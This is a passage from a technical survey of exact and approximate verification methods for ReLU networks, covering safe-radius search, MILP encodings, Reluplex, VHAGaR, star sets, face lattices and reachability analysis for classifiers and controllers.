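Cheng and colleagues compute a safe radius, while Lomuscio and Maganti determine whether any input in a given set produces an output in another given set, but a method for either problem can also solve the other. For a classifier and a reference input, let O be the set of outputs on which a rival class scores at least as high as the original one. If some input within distance r of the reference input produces an output in O, the same is true for every larger distance, because that input is still included. As r grows, the answer to whether O can be reached therefore changes from "no" to "yes" only once, at the safe radius.

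### From queries to a radius and back

Binary search locates this point to within a precision p in log2(R/p) queries, rounded up, where R is the length of the starting interval. For an interval of length 1, a precision of one millionth takes twenty queries. A known misclassified input shortens the search by lowering its upper limit. If an attack has already found one at distance 0.04, six queries are enough for a precision of 0.001. Witnesses returned during the search can also lower the limit. In the small network, a query for r = 0.75 might return the witness (0.65, 0), which lowers the limit to 0.65.

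A MILP can avoid the search by making the distance its objective, as Tjeng and colleagues do. For the maximum norm, they add a variable e that must be at least as large as the change in every coordinate, in either direction. The solver then minimises e over all inputs that the network assigns to another class. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes needs one extra variable per coordinate, as in Cheng and colleagues' program. Euclidean distance needs no extra variables, but the solver must support a quadratic objective, the squared distance. The constraints stay linear, so the obstacle that excludes Euclidean balls from Lomuscio and Maganti's theorem does not arise.

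The safe radius can depend on the choice of norm. For the reference input (−0.1, 0) of the small network, it is 0.65 in the maximum norm and 0.7 in the other two norms, where it is reached at (0.6, 0).

Direct minimisation takes only one run, and if the solver stops early it still reports a lower and an upper limit for the radius. A yes-or-no query has the advantage of confining the input to a small region, where many ReLUs are always on or always off, whereas direct minimisation starts from the whole input domain unless an attack has supplied an upper limit. But queries get harder near the safe radius. In the small network, the LP relaxation with interval bounds proves every r below 0.4 safe without branching, but from 0.4 to 0.6 the solver has to split on the ReLUs. The last few queries of a binary search are therefore often the slowest.

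### Searching with Reluplex

An attack algorithm gives an upper bound on a safe radius, but it cannot rule out a closer misclassified input. A new training method may therefore look successful only because current attacks fail against it. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem by using Reluplex and binary search to compute the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input.

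They used a classifier of handwritten digits with 24 neurons in each hidden layer, fewer than 100 in total. They trained one version normally and another on adversarial examples from a strong iterative attack. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they looked for the nearest input that the network classifies as that digit. The safe radius of an image is the smallest of its nine distances. Each search started from an adversarial example found by an attack and stopped at a precision of 0.001. The averages below include only the searches that finished:

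| Training | Measure of distance | Searches finished | Distance found by the attack | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | largest pixel change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Normal | sum of pixel changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarial | largest pixel change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarial | sum of pixel changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The sum of pixel changes was harder for two reasons. The starting distances were larger, averaging about 7.6 for the normal network, so a search took around 13 queries instead of six. Carlini and colleagues also expressed each absolute value with a ReLU, which added 784 ReLUs to a network that had fewer than 100. These extra ReLUs were unnecessary because each query only sets an upper limit on the sum, for which the linear inequalities that Cheng and colleagues used for absolute values would have been enough.

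When distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the attack's distances averaged about 12 per cent above the true minimum. For some images, the minimum was 30 or 40 per cent below the distance the attack found. Gradient-based attacks can miss the true minimum by getting stuck at a local one. The average gap was about the same for both networks, so there was no sign that the second network had only learned to resist the attack used in its training. Bastani and colleagues had found that problem a year earlier with a different attack.

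The computation finished on both networks for 35 pairs of an image and a wrong digit. For these pairs, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, although in seven of them the distance fell, by 13 per cent on average. Carlini and colleagues describe the overall increase as a proof that the defence works. The proof covers only those 35 pairs, which come from ten images and one small network, and the pairs that finished may not be typical.

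### Minimising the distance with a MILP

Tjeng et al. cite Cheng et al. and Lomuscio and Maganti as earlier work with MILPs, and their verifier keeps the same basic encoding. Much of their improvement comes from better bounds on the neurons. Maximising and minimising each pre-activation with a linear program gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but takes far longer.

Progressive bounds tightening uses linear programs only where they can help. It first computes interval bounds for a neuron. If these show that the ReLU is always on or always off, the method stops there, because more precise bounds would not change the MILP. Otherwise, it solves a linear program for the neuron's upper bound and then, if necessary, another for its lower bound. Neurons in the first layer never need a linear program, because interval bounds are already exact there.

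In a test on a digit classifier, this reduced the average time for computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image. The gain is modest compared with those from using the small region around each image and from giving every neuron separate lower and upper limits.

Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier computed the exact minimum distance in the maximum norm 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so the factor is only approximate, but different hardware is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

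Their results for much larger networks concern yes-or-no queries at a fixed radius. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the radius was 0.1 for the digit classifiers and 8/255 for the network that classifies colour photographs. The time limit was 20 minutes per image. All these networks had been trained for robustness, either on adversarial examples or by minimising a provable bound on the worst-case error. This bound came from a linear program or a semidefinite program, which is a more general kind of optimisation problem.

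| Images | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, on average | Average time | Images undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | limit from a linear program | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 0.31% |
| Digits | limit from a linear program | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| Digits | limit from a linear program | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | none |
| Digits | adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.0% |
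| Digits | adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | none |
| Digits | limit from a semidefinite program | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |

The network with 500 ReLUs took about 20 times as long to verify per image as the one with 107,496. The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, but one has more than four times as many unstable ReLUs and took almost 40 times as long. Verification time also depends on the number of rival classes, because the verifier can drop a class if its highest possible score is below another class's lowest.

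The result for the largest network is less impressive than the network's size suggests. The network misclassifies 73 per cent of the photographs even without any disturbance, so its robustness is relevant only for the remaining 27 per cent.

For several digit classifiers, the verifier determined for every test image whether an attack could cause an error. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the smaller network trained using a bound from a linear program gets 4.38 per cent of the images wrong, including the 1.89 per cent it gets wrong without an attack. A strong iterative attack had found errors on 4.11 per cent, and the best earlier proof had put the figure at no more than 5.82 per cent. More than 95 per cent of the images needed no branching. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

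Attacks become less reliable at larger radii. For a version of this network trained to resist changes of 0.4, the attack found errors on 39 per cent of the images, but the exact figure was 49 per cent. The attack was most likely to fail on images whose safe radius was only slightly smaller than the permitted disturbance. A network with many such images would look much more robust than it is when tested with this attack.

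Tjeng and colleagues also found that small changes to a network can make it much easier to verify. In the network with 500 ReLUs, they set to zero the smallest 80 per cent of the hidden layer's weights and the smallest 25 per cent of the output layer's. The share of undecided images fell from 16.5 to 3.2 per cent, and the ordinary error rate rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent.

### Reusing what earlier queries learned

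Binary search repeats much of its work because each query concerns the same network and reference input. Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) reduced this repetition in Marabou by recording conflicts during branch and bound, much as Planet does. A conflict is a combination of ReLU states that cannot occur together with an undesired output anywhere in the region. In later queries, a SAT solver uses these conflicts to close branches early or to infer the states of other ReLUs.

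A conflict found at one radius remains valid at every smaller radius. If no input in the larger region has that combination of states and an undesired output, no input in the smaller region inside it does either. The conflict may not hold at a larger radius. In the small network with r = 0.5, "first ReLU off" is a conflict, as in the Planet example. With r = 0.7, the input (0.7, −0.7) turns the first ReLU off and gives s = 1.4, which is a violation. A verifier that carried the conflict from 0.5 to 0.7 would wrongly exclude this input.

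This limits how much a binary search can reuse. Once a query proves that a radius is safe, the search tries only larger ones, so it cannot reuse the conflicts from that proof. The reusable conflicts come from queries that found a witness or ran out of time. A query stops as soon as it finds a witness, and it may have closed only a few branches by then.

Elsaleh and colleagues tried to compute the safe radius in the maximum norm for 1,000 digit images, to a precision of 0.001. The network was a fully connected classifier from the 2021 verification competition. Without reusing conflicts, Marabou computed the radius for 160 images. With reuse, it computed 185, and the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but they closed a branch or fixed a ReLU only about eight times.

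Even with reuse, more than four-fifths of the images remained unsettled. These figures do not represent the field as a whole, because they come only from Marabou, which had already done poorly on image classifiers in Botoeva and colleagues' comparison. They still show how much harder it can be to find an exact radius than to answer a single yes-or-no question. Marabou has to settle a series of queries for each image, including some very close to the point where the answer changes. After a timeout, the search tries a radius elsewhere in the interval, but it cannot reach the required precision without settling some of the hard queries.

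### Linking two copies of a network

This difficulty is greater for a guarantee that covers all inputs, which needs two copies of the network. The basic encoding connects the copies only at the input, by limiting the distance between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues (2022) also connected them at every hidden neuron.

They measure Katz and colleagues' version of global robustness, which limits how far an output can move, rather than maximum resilience. They cite Cheng and colleagues for the big-M encoding of ReLUs but credit the two-copy approach to Reluplex.

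The basic encoding works if the solver treats every ReLU exactly. If it relaxes the ReLUs in each copy separately, it loses the information that the copies have similar values. Suppose both inputs of the small network lie between −1 and 1, and each can change by at most 0.1. The score s can then change by at most 0.2. Interval bounds on each copy show only that s lies between 0 and 4, so they allow a change of 4.

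Wang and colleagues add variables for the difference between corresponding neurons in the two copies. Let Δz be the difference between the two pre-activations and Δx the difference between the two ReLU outputs. Δx always lies between 0 and Δz, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. In the small network, each Δz lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU's output changes by at most 0.2. This step alone reduces the bound on the change in s from 4 to 0.4.

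A linear relaxation improves it further. If Δz lies between a lower limit l ≤ 0 and an upper limit u ≥ 0, which are not both zero, then

l·(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δx ≤ u·(Δz − l)/(u − l).

In the small network, the right-hand side is (Δz + 0.2)/2. The two pre-activation differences add up to twice the change in x1, so their sum is at most 0.2. Adding the limits for the two ReLUs therefore shows that s changes by at most 0.3, although the true maximum is 0.2.

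Wang and colleagues handle larger networks by splitting them into overlapping groups of two or three layers. They compute ranges for the values and differences in one group and use them as input ranges for the next. They also keep exact binary variables for a limited number of neurons where the relaxation may be least accurate. The result is always a valid upper limit on the change in the output, but it is usually higher than the true maximum.

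The first experiments used networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. With 16 hidden neurons, the version of Reluplex in Marabou took eight hours to find the exact answer, while a MILP with the basic encoding took under a second. The new method took 50 seconds on the network with 64 hidden neurons, which was too large for both exact methods. On the four smaller networks, the new method's limits were 13 to 40 per cent above the exact values.

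The largest network was a digit classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the method took 3.5 hours to prove that two of the ten class scores could change by at most 1.521 and 1.175. Attacks on images in the data set moved these scores by 0.519 and 0.407, so the true maximum change for each score lies between the attack result and the proven limit. If one of these classes leads the other by more than 1.521 + 1.175, or about 2.7, no permitted pixel change can reverse their order.

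Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated car that follows another and estimates the distance from camera images. They proved that pixel changes of up to 2/255 move the estimate by at most 0.0568. The estimate's error on undisturbed images was at most 0.0730, so the total error is at most 0.1298. A separate analysis of the car's controller showed that it remains safe with errors of up to 0.14. Cheng and colleagues had proposed this kind of contract between components.

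The weak point of the argument is the figure of 0.0730, which is the largest error on a data set, because other images could produce a larger one. More than 1,000 minutes of simulation with disturbances of up to 2/255 produced no violation of the 0.14 limit. With disturbances of 10/255, about 17 per cent of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

### VHAGaR: from a disturbance to a confidence

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) returned to the question of whether a disturbance changes the network's decision. Their verifier, VHAGaR, reverses Cheng and colleagues' calculation by fixing the disturbance and computing how confident the network must be to tolerate it.

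VHAGaR measures confidence as the winning class's logit minus the highest rival logit. Cheng and colleagues' ratio α corresponds to a difference of ln α.

In the small network, the two questions have inverse answers. If each input coordinate can change by at most t, the score s changes by at most 2t, so class A keeps its place whenever its lead is greater than 2t. A lead of 2t or less is not enough in general. For example, at (0.6 − t, 0), class A leads by exactly 2t, and a change of t in x1 produces a tie. Maximum resilience was half the lead, so a lead of 0.6 corresponds to a disturbance of 0.3 in both calculations. Class B never leads by more than 0.8, so once t reaches 0.4, no input of class B has the required lead.

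For any network, the largest tolerated disturbance never decreases as the required lead increases. A graph of one against the other can therefore be read from either axis if both measures use the same norm and k = 1. Each run of either method finds one point on the graph.

Cheng and colleagues minimise the disturbance subject to a minimum lead. VHAGaR reverses these roles by limiting the disturbance and maximising the lead among inputs whose decision can still change. The required lead is the smallest representable number above that maximum. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns lower and upper bounds on the answer.

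Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not cite Cheng and colleagues. They state that earlier work on global robustness could not give a precise guarantee about when a classifier's decision stays the same, although maximum resilience with k = 1 is such a guarantee. Their tool, VHAGaR, is connected to Cheng and colleagues' 2017 paper indirectly, because it uses the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, who cite that paper, and is a module of their software.

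VHAGaR speeds up the search with two techniques. One uses relations between the copies that follow from the type of disturbance. If the disturbance turns one pixel black, a convolutional neuron that does not receive that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one binary variable can serve for the pair. A neuron that receives the pixel with a positive weight cannot have a higher value in the disturbed copy, so if its ReLU is off for the original image, it is also off for the disturbed one. VHAGaR propagates such relations from layer to layer and solves small optimisation problems to find more.

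The other technique is an attack that changes the original inputs as well as the disturbances. It starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of leads and looks for confident inputs whose decision a disturbance can change. The best one gives the solver a lower limit on the answer. If a ReLU is in the same state, on or off, for more than 95 per cent of the inputs found, the solver also receives that state as a hint. A bad hint can slow the solver but cannot make the answer wrong.

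### What VHAGaR found

The networks in the experiments had between 20 and 2,077 neurons and classified digits, clothing or small colour photographs. For each pair of an original class and a wrong class, the solver had three hours. The results for a digit classifier with 550 neurons show how much depends on the disturbance. The required lead is an average over the pairs of classes, as a percentage of the highest lead that any input can reach:

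| Disturbance | Required lead | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by up to 0.05 | between 23% and 44% | 180 minutes |
| Each pixel changes by up to 0.1 | between 49% and 59% | 166 minutes |
| All pixels brighten equally, by up to 0.1 | between 15% and 22% | 180 minutes |
| A square of 9 by 9 pixels turns black | 36% | 1.2 minutes |
| The image rotates by 10° | between 80% and 81% | 1.6 minutes |
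| The image shifts by 1 to 3 pixels in each direction | 93% | 3.8 minutes |

Rotations and shifts, which hardly affect a human reader, require the highest leads. Cheng and colleagues had warned that limits on the sum of pixel changes do not generally cover such transformations. VHAGaR can test them directly, but it handles only one fixed rotation angle at a time.

The required lead also depends on the wrong class. When a 5-by-5 square near the centre turns black, no image that the network classifies as a 5 with a lead above 2 can be reclassified as a 4. The lead has to be above 13 to rule out reclassification as a 0.

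Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with a binary search that used Marabou. VHAGaR was 131 times faster, and the average gap between its lower and upper limits was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. The 154.7 figure exaggerates Marabou's weakness, because many of its upper limits were far above 100 per cent. No input can have a lead above 100 per cent, so capping the limits there would have reduced the gap.

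The same MILP without VHAGaR's two techniques is a better baseline for measuring what they add. VHAGaR was 79 times faster than this baseline, but only 1.7 times faster than a version that lacked just the attack, so most of the gain came from the relations between the copies. For a black square of 3 by 3 pixels, the solver ran for the full three hours without an exact answer when it lacked these relations, and finished in less than a minute with them. For changes in brightness, they only about halved the time. If every pixel can change independently in either direction, the disturbance itself provides no such relations, which helps to explain the long times in the first two rows of the table. This case is also the closest to Cheng and colleagues' measure.

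For independent pixel changes, a user can check the required lead on the disturbed image during operation, for the same reason as in Cheng and colleagues' contract with k = 1. This doesn't work when part of the image has turned black, because VHAGaR analysed blacking out pixels, not restoring them. The proof then applies only if the network had the required lead on the original image, which the user cannot see.

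The experiments also bear on the main objection to maximum resilience, that meaningless inputs may determine its value. For the classifier in the table, the most confident images in the data set reach only 30 per cent of the highest possible lead, averaged over the classes. Pixel changes of 0.1 require a lead of at least 49 per cent, so on these averages the guarantee does not cover even the most confident real images. The same is true of the black square, the rotation and the shifts. Adversarial training gave a better result. In a digit classifier with 100 neurons trained this way, the most confident images reach 73 per cent, and pixel changes of 0.05 require a lead of only 58 per cent.

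## From a yes-or-no answer to the whole output set

Lomuscio and Maganti's program answers one query at a time, but it implicitly describes the whole output set. Without the constraints for O, the output values in its solutions are exactly the outputs that the network can produce from I. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the general result that each activation pattern contributes one polyhedron of neuron values, and that the union of these polyhedra, projected onto the inputs and outputs, is exactly the set of the network's input-output pairs. Later methods differ in how much of this union they represent explicitly.

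### The range of one output

For a single output, a range may be enough. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, compute an interval that contains every value of the output and is too wide by at most a chosen tolerance δ at each end. They use the same big-M encoding as Lomuscio and Maganti, but their program maximises the output and, in a separate run, minimises it. A MILP solver could do this alone. Their tool, Sherlock, alternates the solver with a local search that takes much less computation:

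1. Starting from any input in I, Sherlock keeps the current activation pattern. The network is then affine, and a linear program finds the largest output on that polyhedron. The best input usually lies on the boundary, so a tiny random change moves the search into a neighbouring polyhedron, where it continues in the same way.
2. When the local search stops making progress, the MILP solver looks for any input whose output beats the best value so far by at least δ.
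3. If the solver finds one, the local search continues from there. If none exists, the best value plus δ is a proven upper limit.

Each round raises the best value by at least δ, so the process must end.

In the small network, suppose both inputs lie within 0.5 of zero, δ is 0.05, and the search starts at (−0.1, 0). Both ReLUs are off at that input, so s is 0 on the whole polyhedron and the local search cannot increase it. The MILP solver then looks for an input with s ≥ 0.05 and might return (0, 0.05). Only the first ReLU is on at that input, so s = x1 + x2, and solving the linear program gives (0.5, 0.5), where s = 1. No input gives s ≥ 1.05, so the upper limit is 1.05, compared with a true maximum of 1.

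Dutta and colleagues tested 16 networks. On a single core, the local search helped on the six largest, while the plain MILP was faster on the smaller ones. For a network with 3,057 neurons, Sherlock took 67 minutes and the plain MILP took 15 hours. The largest network, with 6,845 neurons, took Sherlock only three and a half minutes. This is weak evidence of how the method scales, because the first local search happened to find the true maximum and the LP relaxation was enough to prove it. Reluplex confirmed the computed range for six networks and stopped with an internal error on the other ten.

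### Several outputs at once

When a network has several outputs, their separate ranges form a box, which does not capture how the outputs depend on one another. Suppose the small network's outputs are its two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and both inputs again lie within 0.5 of zero. Each neuron takes values from 0 to 1, so the box is the unit square. The exact output set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is half as large because h1 + h2 never exceeds 1.

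Maximising other linear functions of the outputs gives a tighter enclosure. For any list of coefficients a, let b be the maximum of a·y over all outputs y. Every output then satisfies a·y ≤ b, and several such inequalities define a polytope that contains the output set. In the example, the maximum of h1 + h2 is 1, and the inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 1 cuts the square down to the exact triangle. Each inequality requires solving one optimisation problem. An upper bound on the maximum gives a valid but looser inequality.

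No number of inequalities can make the enclosure exact if the output set is not convex. Suppose x1 is always 0 and x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Then h1 = max(0, x2) and h2 = max(0, −x2), so at most one of them is positive. The output set is L-shaped, consisting of the segments from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and to (0, 0.5). Any polytope that contains both segments also contains (0.25, 0.25), which the network never produces.

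In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019) show that this matters on an ACAS Xu network. They asked whether the scores for a strong left and a strong right turn could fall within two narrow ranges at the same time. Sherlock's box could not rule this out, but the exact set did. Lomuscio and Maganti's program could also settle the question with a single query, because it keeps all the outputs together, so Tran, Musau and colleagues go too far in concluding that only an exact set can settle such questions.

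### Pushing polyhedra through the layers

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, compute the exact output set one layer at a time. The weights and biases of a layer turn a polyhedron into another polyhedron. The ReLUs then leave it unchanged if all pre-activations are positive, and shrink it to a single point if none are. If the signs vary, each combination of signs gives a separate piece, so a layer with n neurons can produce up to 2^n pieces, all of which go to the next layer. To verify a property, Xiang and colleagues check whether any piece of the final set overlaps the undesired outputs.

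Tran, Musau and colleagues treat the neurons of a layer one by one. They first use linear programs to find the range of each pre-activation, and skip every neuron that is always on. If a neuron's pre-activation can be either negative or positive, they split each polyhedron along the hyperplane where it is zero, leave the positive part unchanged, and set that neuron's coordinate to zero in the negative part.

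In the small network, the first step turns the input box into a diamond of pre-activations with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first ReLU keeps the right half and flattens the left half onto the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). This segment is already an edge of the right half, so we can discard it. The second ReLU keeps the upper part of the right half, which is the triangle from before, and flattens the lower part onto the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which is an edge of that triangle. Although the network has four activation patterns on this input box, its exact output set is one triangle.

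Tran, Musau and colleagues report six exact sets for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. The sets consist of between 16 and 345 polyhedra. The smallest took four minutes to compute on a four-core computer, and the largest took 77 minutes.

### Star sets

Much of that time goes into converting polyhedra between a list of inequalities and a list of corners, which can take very long. The solver uses both lists because it can easily split a polyhedron by adding an inequality, and easily map it through a layer by mapping each corner. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2019) avoids the conversion by using star sets.

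A star consists of a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and linear constraints on m coefficients α1, …, αm. It contains all points

c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. Each operation changes only part of this description:

- **Affine map.** A layer with weights W and bias b replaces c with W·c + b and each basis vector v with W·v. The constraints stay the same.
- **Split at zero.** Each half gets one more constraint on the coefficients. The centre and the basis vectors stay the same.
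- **Projection.** To set a neuron's output to zero, the method sets that neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.

For the small network, the starting star has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5. The coefficients are therefore the inputs x1 and x2 themselves. The weights change the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the two ReLUs then produce four stars:

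| h1 | h2 | Basis vectors | Added constraints | Outputs of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | the triangle |
| on | off | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) |
| off | on | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) |
| off | off | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | the point (0, 0) |

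The last three stars add nothing to the triangle, but they record which inputs lead to those outputs.

Tran and colleagues report that exact star sets verified ACAS Xu properties 19 times as fast as Reluplex on average, but they used 90 cores for the star sets, and Reluplex does not run in parallel. On one query that they also ran on a single core, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. With ten cores, the star method took 80 seconds. Stars are easy to divide among cores because each one passes through the remaining layers independently.

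### Face lattices

The star method has to solve linear programs to find out whether a neuron splits a star. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, instead check the corners of a polytope (a bounded polyhedron). A face lattice lists all the polytope's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and records which faces contain which. A neuron splits the polytope if its pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others. The cut creates a new corner on every edge whose ends have opposite signs, and it divides every face that contains such an edge. The method can therefore build both halves from the lattice without any optimisation.

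Yang and colleagues apply these cuts to the input set and store one affine function for each piece, so they also know which inputs each output comes from. They compared their method with others on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of five hours per network. ReluVal, one of these, only answers yes-or-no queries, which it does by repeatedly splitting the input ranges and applying interval arithmetic. The total times were:

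| Method | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 17 timeouts | 2 timeouts | 7.9 hours | 3.3 hours |
| ReluVal | 8 minutes | 7.8 hours | 13 minutes | 1 minute |
| Exact star sets | 31 timeouts | 31 timeouts | 2.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Face lattices | 8.7 hours | 4 minutes | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |

Properties 1 and 2 concern the same inputs, so the output sets computed for property 1 also serve for property 2. The four minutes for property 2 therefore appear to cover little more than the final check. This reuse is the advantage of computing a whole set, but it makes the comparison with the other methods on property 2 unfair. On property 1, ReluVal was far faster because it only had to show that one score stays below a threshold.

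Face lattices are also practical only for networks with few inputs. A box in d dimensions has 3^d faces, counting the box itself. That is 243 faces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about 10^374 for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Yang and colleagues list the lattice's complexity in high dimensions as a weakness of their method.

### How many pieces there are

Each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, but in practice the growth is much slower. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, give N^d as a better estimate than 2^N. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and 5 inputs, so the estimate is 300^5, or about 2·10^12, instead of about 10^90. A query usually covers only a small part of the input space, which reduces the number further.

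The number of pieces is still large and hard to predict. Yang and colleagues found 462,833 pieces for one network with 3,057 ReLUs and only 236,062 for a related one with 3,822. Vincent and Schwager know of no method that accurately estimates the number without listing the pieces. According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), listing every piece is practical only for networks with up to thousands of neurons, and most modern networks have at least ten times as many.

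A method that works layer by layer completes no pieces until it reaches the last layer. Vincent and Schwager instead explore the input space one polyhedron at a time. They start from any polyhedron and cross each of its faces into the neighbour behind it, where one or more ReLUs have switched state. In the small network, crossing the line x1 = x2 from the region where both ReLUs are on turns the second one off. If the computation stops early, the pieces found so far are still exact, and if one of them contains a violation, the search can end. The program also needs less memory, because it can move finished pieces to disk and keep only their activation patterns in memory.

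Hybrid zonotopes avoid the long list by describing the exact set with binary as well as continuous coefficients. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the size of this description grows only in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs. Answering a question about the set is still difficult, because it involves choosing values for the binary coefficients, much as in Lomuscio and Maganti's program.

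### One enclosure instead of many pieces

Most tools for larger networks give up exactness and carry a single set through all the layers. Tran and colleagues do this with stars. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z between l and u, they introduce a new coefficient for the output x and require

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z and x ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. The star never splits, but it gains one coefficient and three constraints for each unstable neuron.

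Zonotopes are simpler than stars because each coefficient has its own lower and upper limit, and no constraint links one coefficient to another. Adding up absolute values then gives the limits of every neuron, without a linear program. But the method can't use the triangle, so it has to enclose the ReLU in a parallelogram, which allows the output to be negative.

For the small network with inputs within 0.5 of zero, the range of s is:

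| Method | Range of s |
|---|---|
| Exact set | 0 to 1 |
| Star with triangles | 0 to 1.5 |
| Zonotope | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Interval bounds | 0 to 2 |

Tran and colleagues compared the methods on 17 ACAS Xu queries whose properties hold. Zonotopes took about a tenth of a second or less per query but proved only five. Single stars proved 16 and took between 5 and 14 seconds.

An enclosure can also prove a lower bound on a safe radius. For one digit image and a classifier with 140 neurons, the exact star method found that the decision is stable for pixel changes of up to 0.0036. The single-star enclosure proved stability up to 0.00269 (75 per cent of the true value), and the zonotope enclosure up to 0.00248 (69 per cent). For classifiers with 250 or more neurons, the exact method ran out of time after an hour, so it was unknown how far the enclosures' bounds fell below the true radius.

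### Every input that fails

Exact stars can be used to find the whole region of faulty inputs, rather than a single example, because their coefficients still represent the original inputs. Suppose the inputs of the small network lie within 0.7 of zero and outputs with s ≥ 1.2 are undesired. Adding the condition s ≥ 1.2 to the four stars leaves three non-empty pieces. One is the strip where x1 is at least 0.6 and |x2| is at most x1. The other two are small triangles at the corners (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Together they cover 7.7 per cent of the input box, and every other input in the box is safe.

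Tran and colleagues did the same for an ACAS Xu network and a property they made up for the purpose. The output set consisted of 421 stars, 60 of which contained violations. Since they already had this set, finding all the inputs that caused the violations took less than a second. Yang and colleagues found that the inputs for which another ACAS Xu network violates property 2 form a union of 104 polytopes. Tran and colleagues suggest using such regions to generate training data, since every point in them is an adversarial example.

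### Following a control loop

Output sets are especially useful for controllers, because the states a system can reach after one step are the starting states of the next. Dutta and colleagues trained one network to imitate a physical system with three state variables and another to control it. They enclosed the possible states after each step in a box and stopped when the box lay within 0.05 of the target. The result applies only to the network that imitates the system, a limitation Akintunde and colleagues also faced with their models.

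When a method starts each step from the previous enclosure, any unreachable states in that enclosure produce more unreachable states in the next one, so the enclosure may grow even while the real system settles down. Exact sets avoid this error, but their pieces can multiply at every step. The 2026 work on hybrid zonotopes compromises by treating only a chosen number of unstable ReLUs exactly. It ranks them by how much they are likely to affect the result and replaces the rest with triangle relaxations.

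Vincent and Schwager also work backwards, computing all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. They start with a small region around a resting point to which the system is known to return, then repeatedly add the states that enter the region in one step. Every state collected this way eventually leads to the resting point. This guarantee has no time limit, whereas the programs of Akintunde and colleagues cover a fixed number of steps. The largest example was a model of an aircraft that uses camera images to stay on course while taxiing. It had about 100,000 polyhedra, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier examples of this kind of analysis.

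### Set-based tools in 2026

The star methods became part of NNV, a MATLAB tool from the group of Tran and Johnson. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV now handles convolutional and recurrent networks as well as control systems, and uses exact sets or enclosures depending on the size of the problem. The latest version, described in *NNV3* (2026), extends stars to videos, graphs and small changes in a network's weights. All of these use the same template of a centre, basis vectors and constraints on the coefficients. CORA, another MATLAB toolbox, mainly uses zonotopes.

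Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, use products of variables to get tighter enclosures. The conditions x ≥ 0, x ≥ z and x·(z − x) ≥ 0 describe a ReLU exactly, because the product can be non-negative only if x is 0 or z. A semidefinite program then bounds one linear function of the outputs at a time. It is still a relaxation, and much of its error comes from treating the neurons separately. Khalife and colleagues reduce the error by linking neurons in groups of up to ten and by computing better limits for each layer. They compared the range of the "clear of conflict" score for the inputs of ACAS Xu property 1, averaged over the networks:

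| Method | Width of the range | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, linked neurons and better limits | 93 | 258 s per bound, plus preparation |
| Quadratic, separate neurons | 182 | 8.3 s per bound |
| NNV | 332 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds | 373 | 3.1 s per network |
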